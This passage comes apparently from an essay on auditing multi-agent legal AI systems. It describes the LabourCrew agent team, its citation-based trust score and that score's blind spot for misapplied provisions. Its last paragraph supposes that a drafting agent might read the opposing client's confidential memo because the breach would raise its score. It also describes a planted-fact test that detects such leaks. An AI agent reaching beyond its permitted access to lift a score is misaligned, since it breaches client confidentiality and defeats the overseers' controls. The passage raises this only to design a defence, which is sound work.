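*LabourCrew* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of tracing into a team of eleven agents that answers questions about Bangladeshi labour law. The agents arguing for the worker and the employer may cite only passages from a shared record. An auditor looks for missing evidence and for contradictions between the two sides. When one of these advocates fails, the system logs the failure under that agent's name. Faria and colleagues report a false-accept rate of 8.1% on 500 test questions, below their target of 10%.

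The trust score behind those decisions gives 80% of its weight to whether cited passages exist, whether quotations are exact and how the system found them. The other 20% is the agent's own confidence. A claim that quotes a real provision but misapplies it could therefore score highly. The record helps a lawyer trace a mistake to its source, but the lawyer still has to recognise it.

The third reason is confidentiality. A law firm may need to keep one client's documents from staff who work for another client, and agents in separate roles may need the same barrier. A drafting agent that read the other side's confidential memo might write a better contract, so the breach could raise the score for the final text. An evaluator could test for such breaches by placing a distinctive invented fact in a file that only one agent may read, then searching the other agents' messages and drafts for it.
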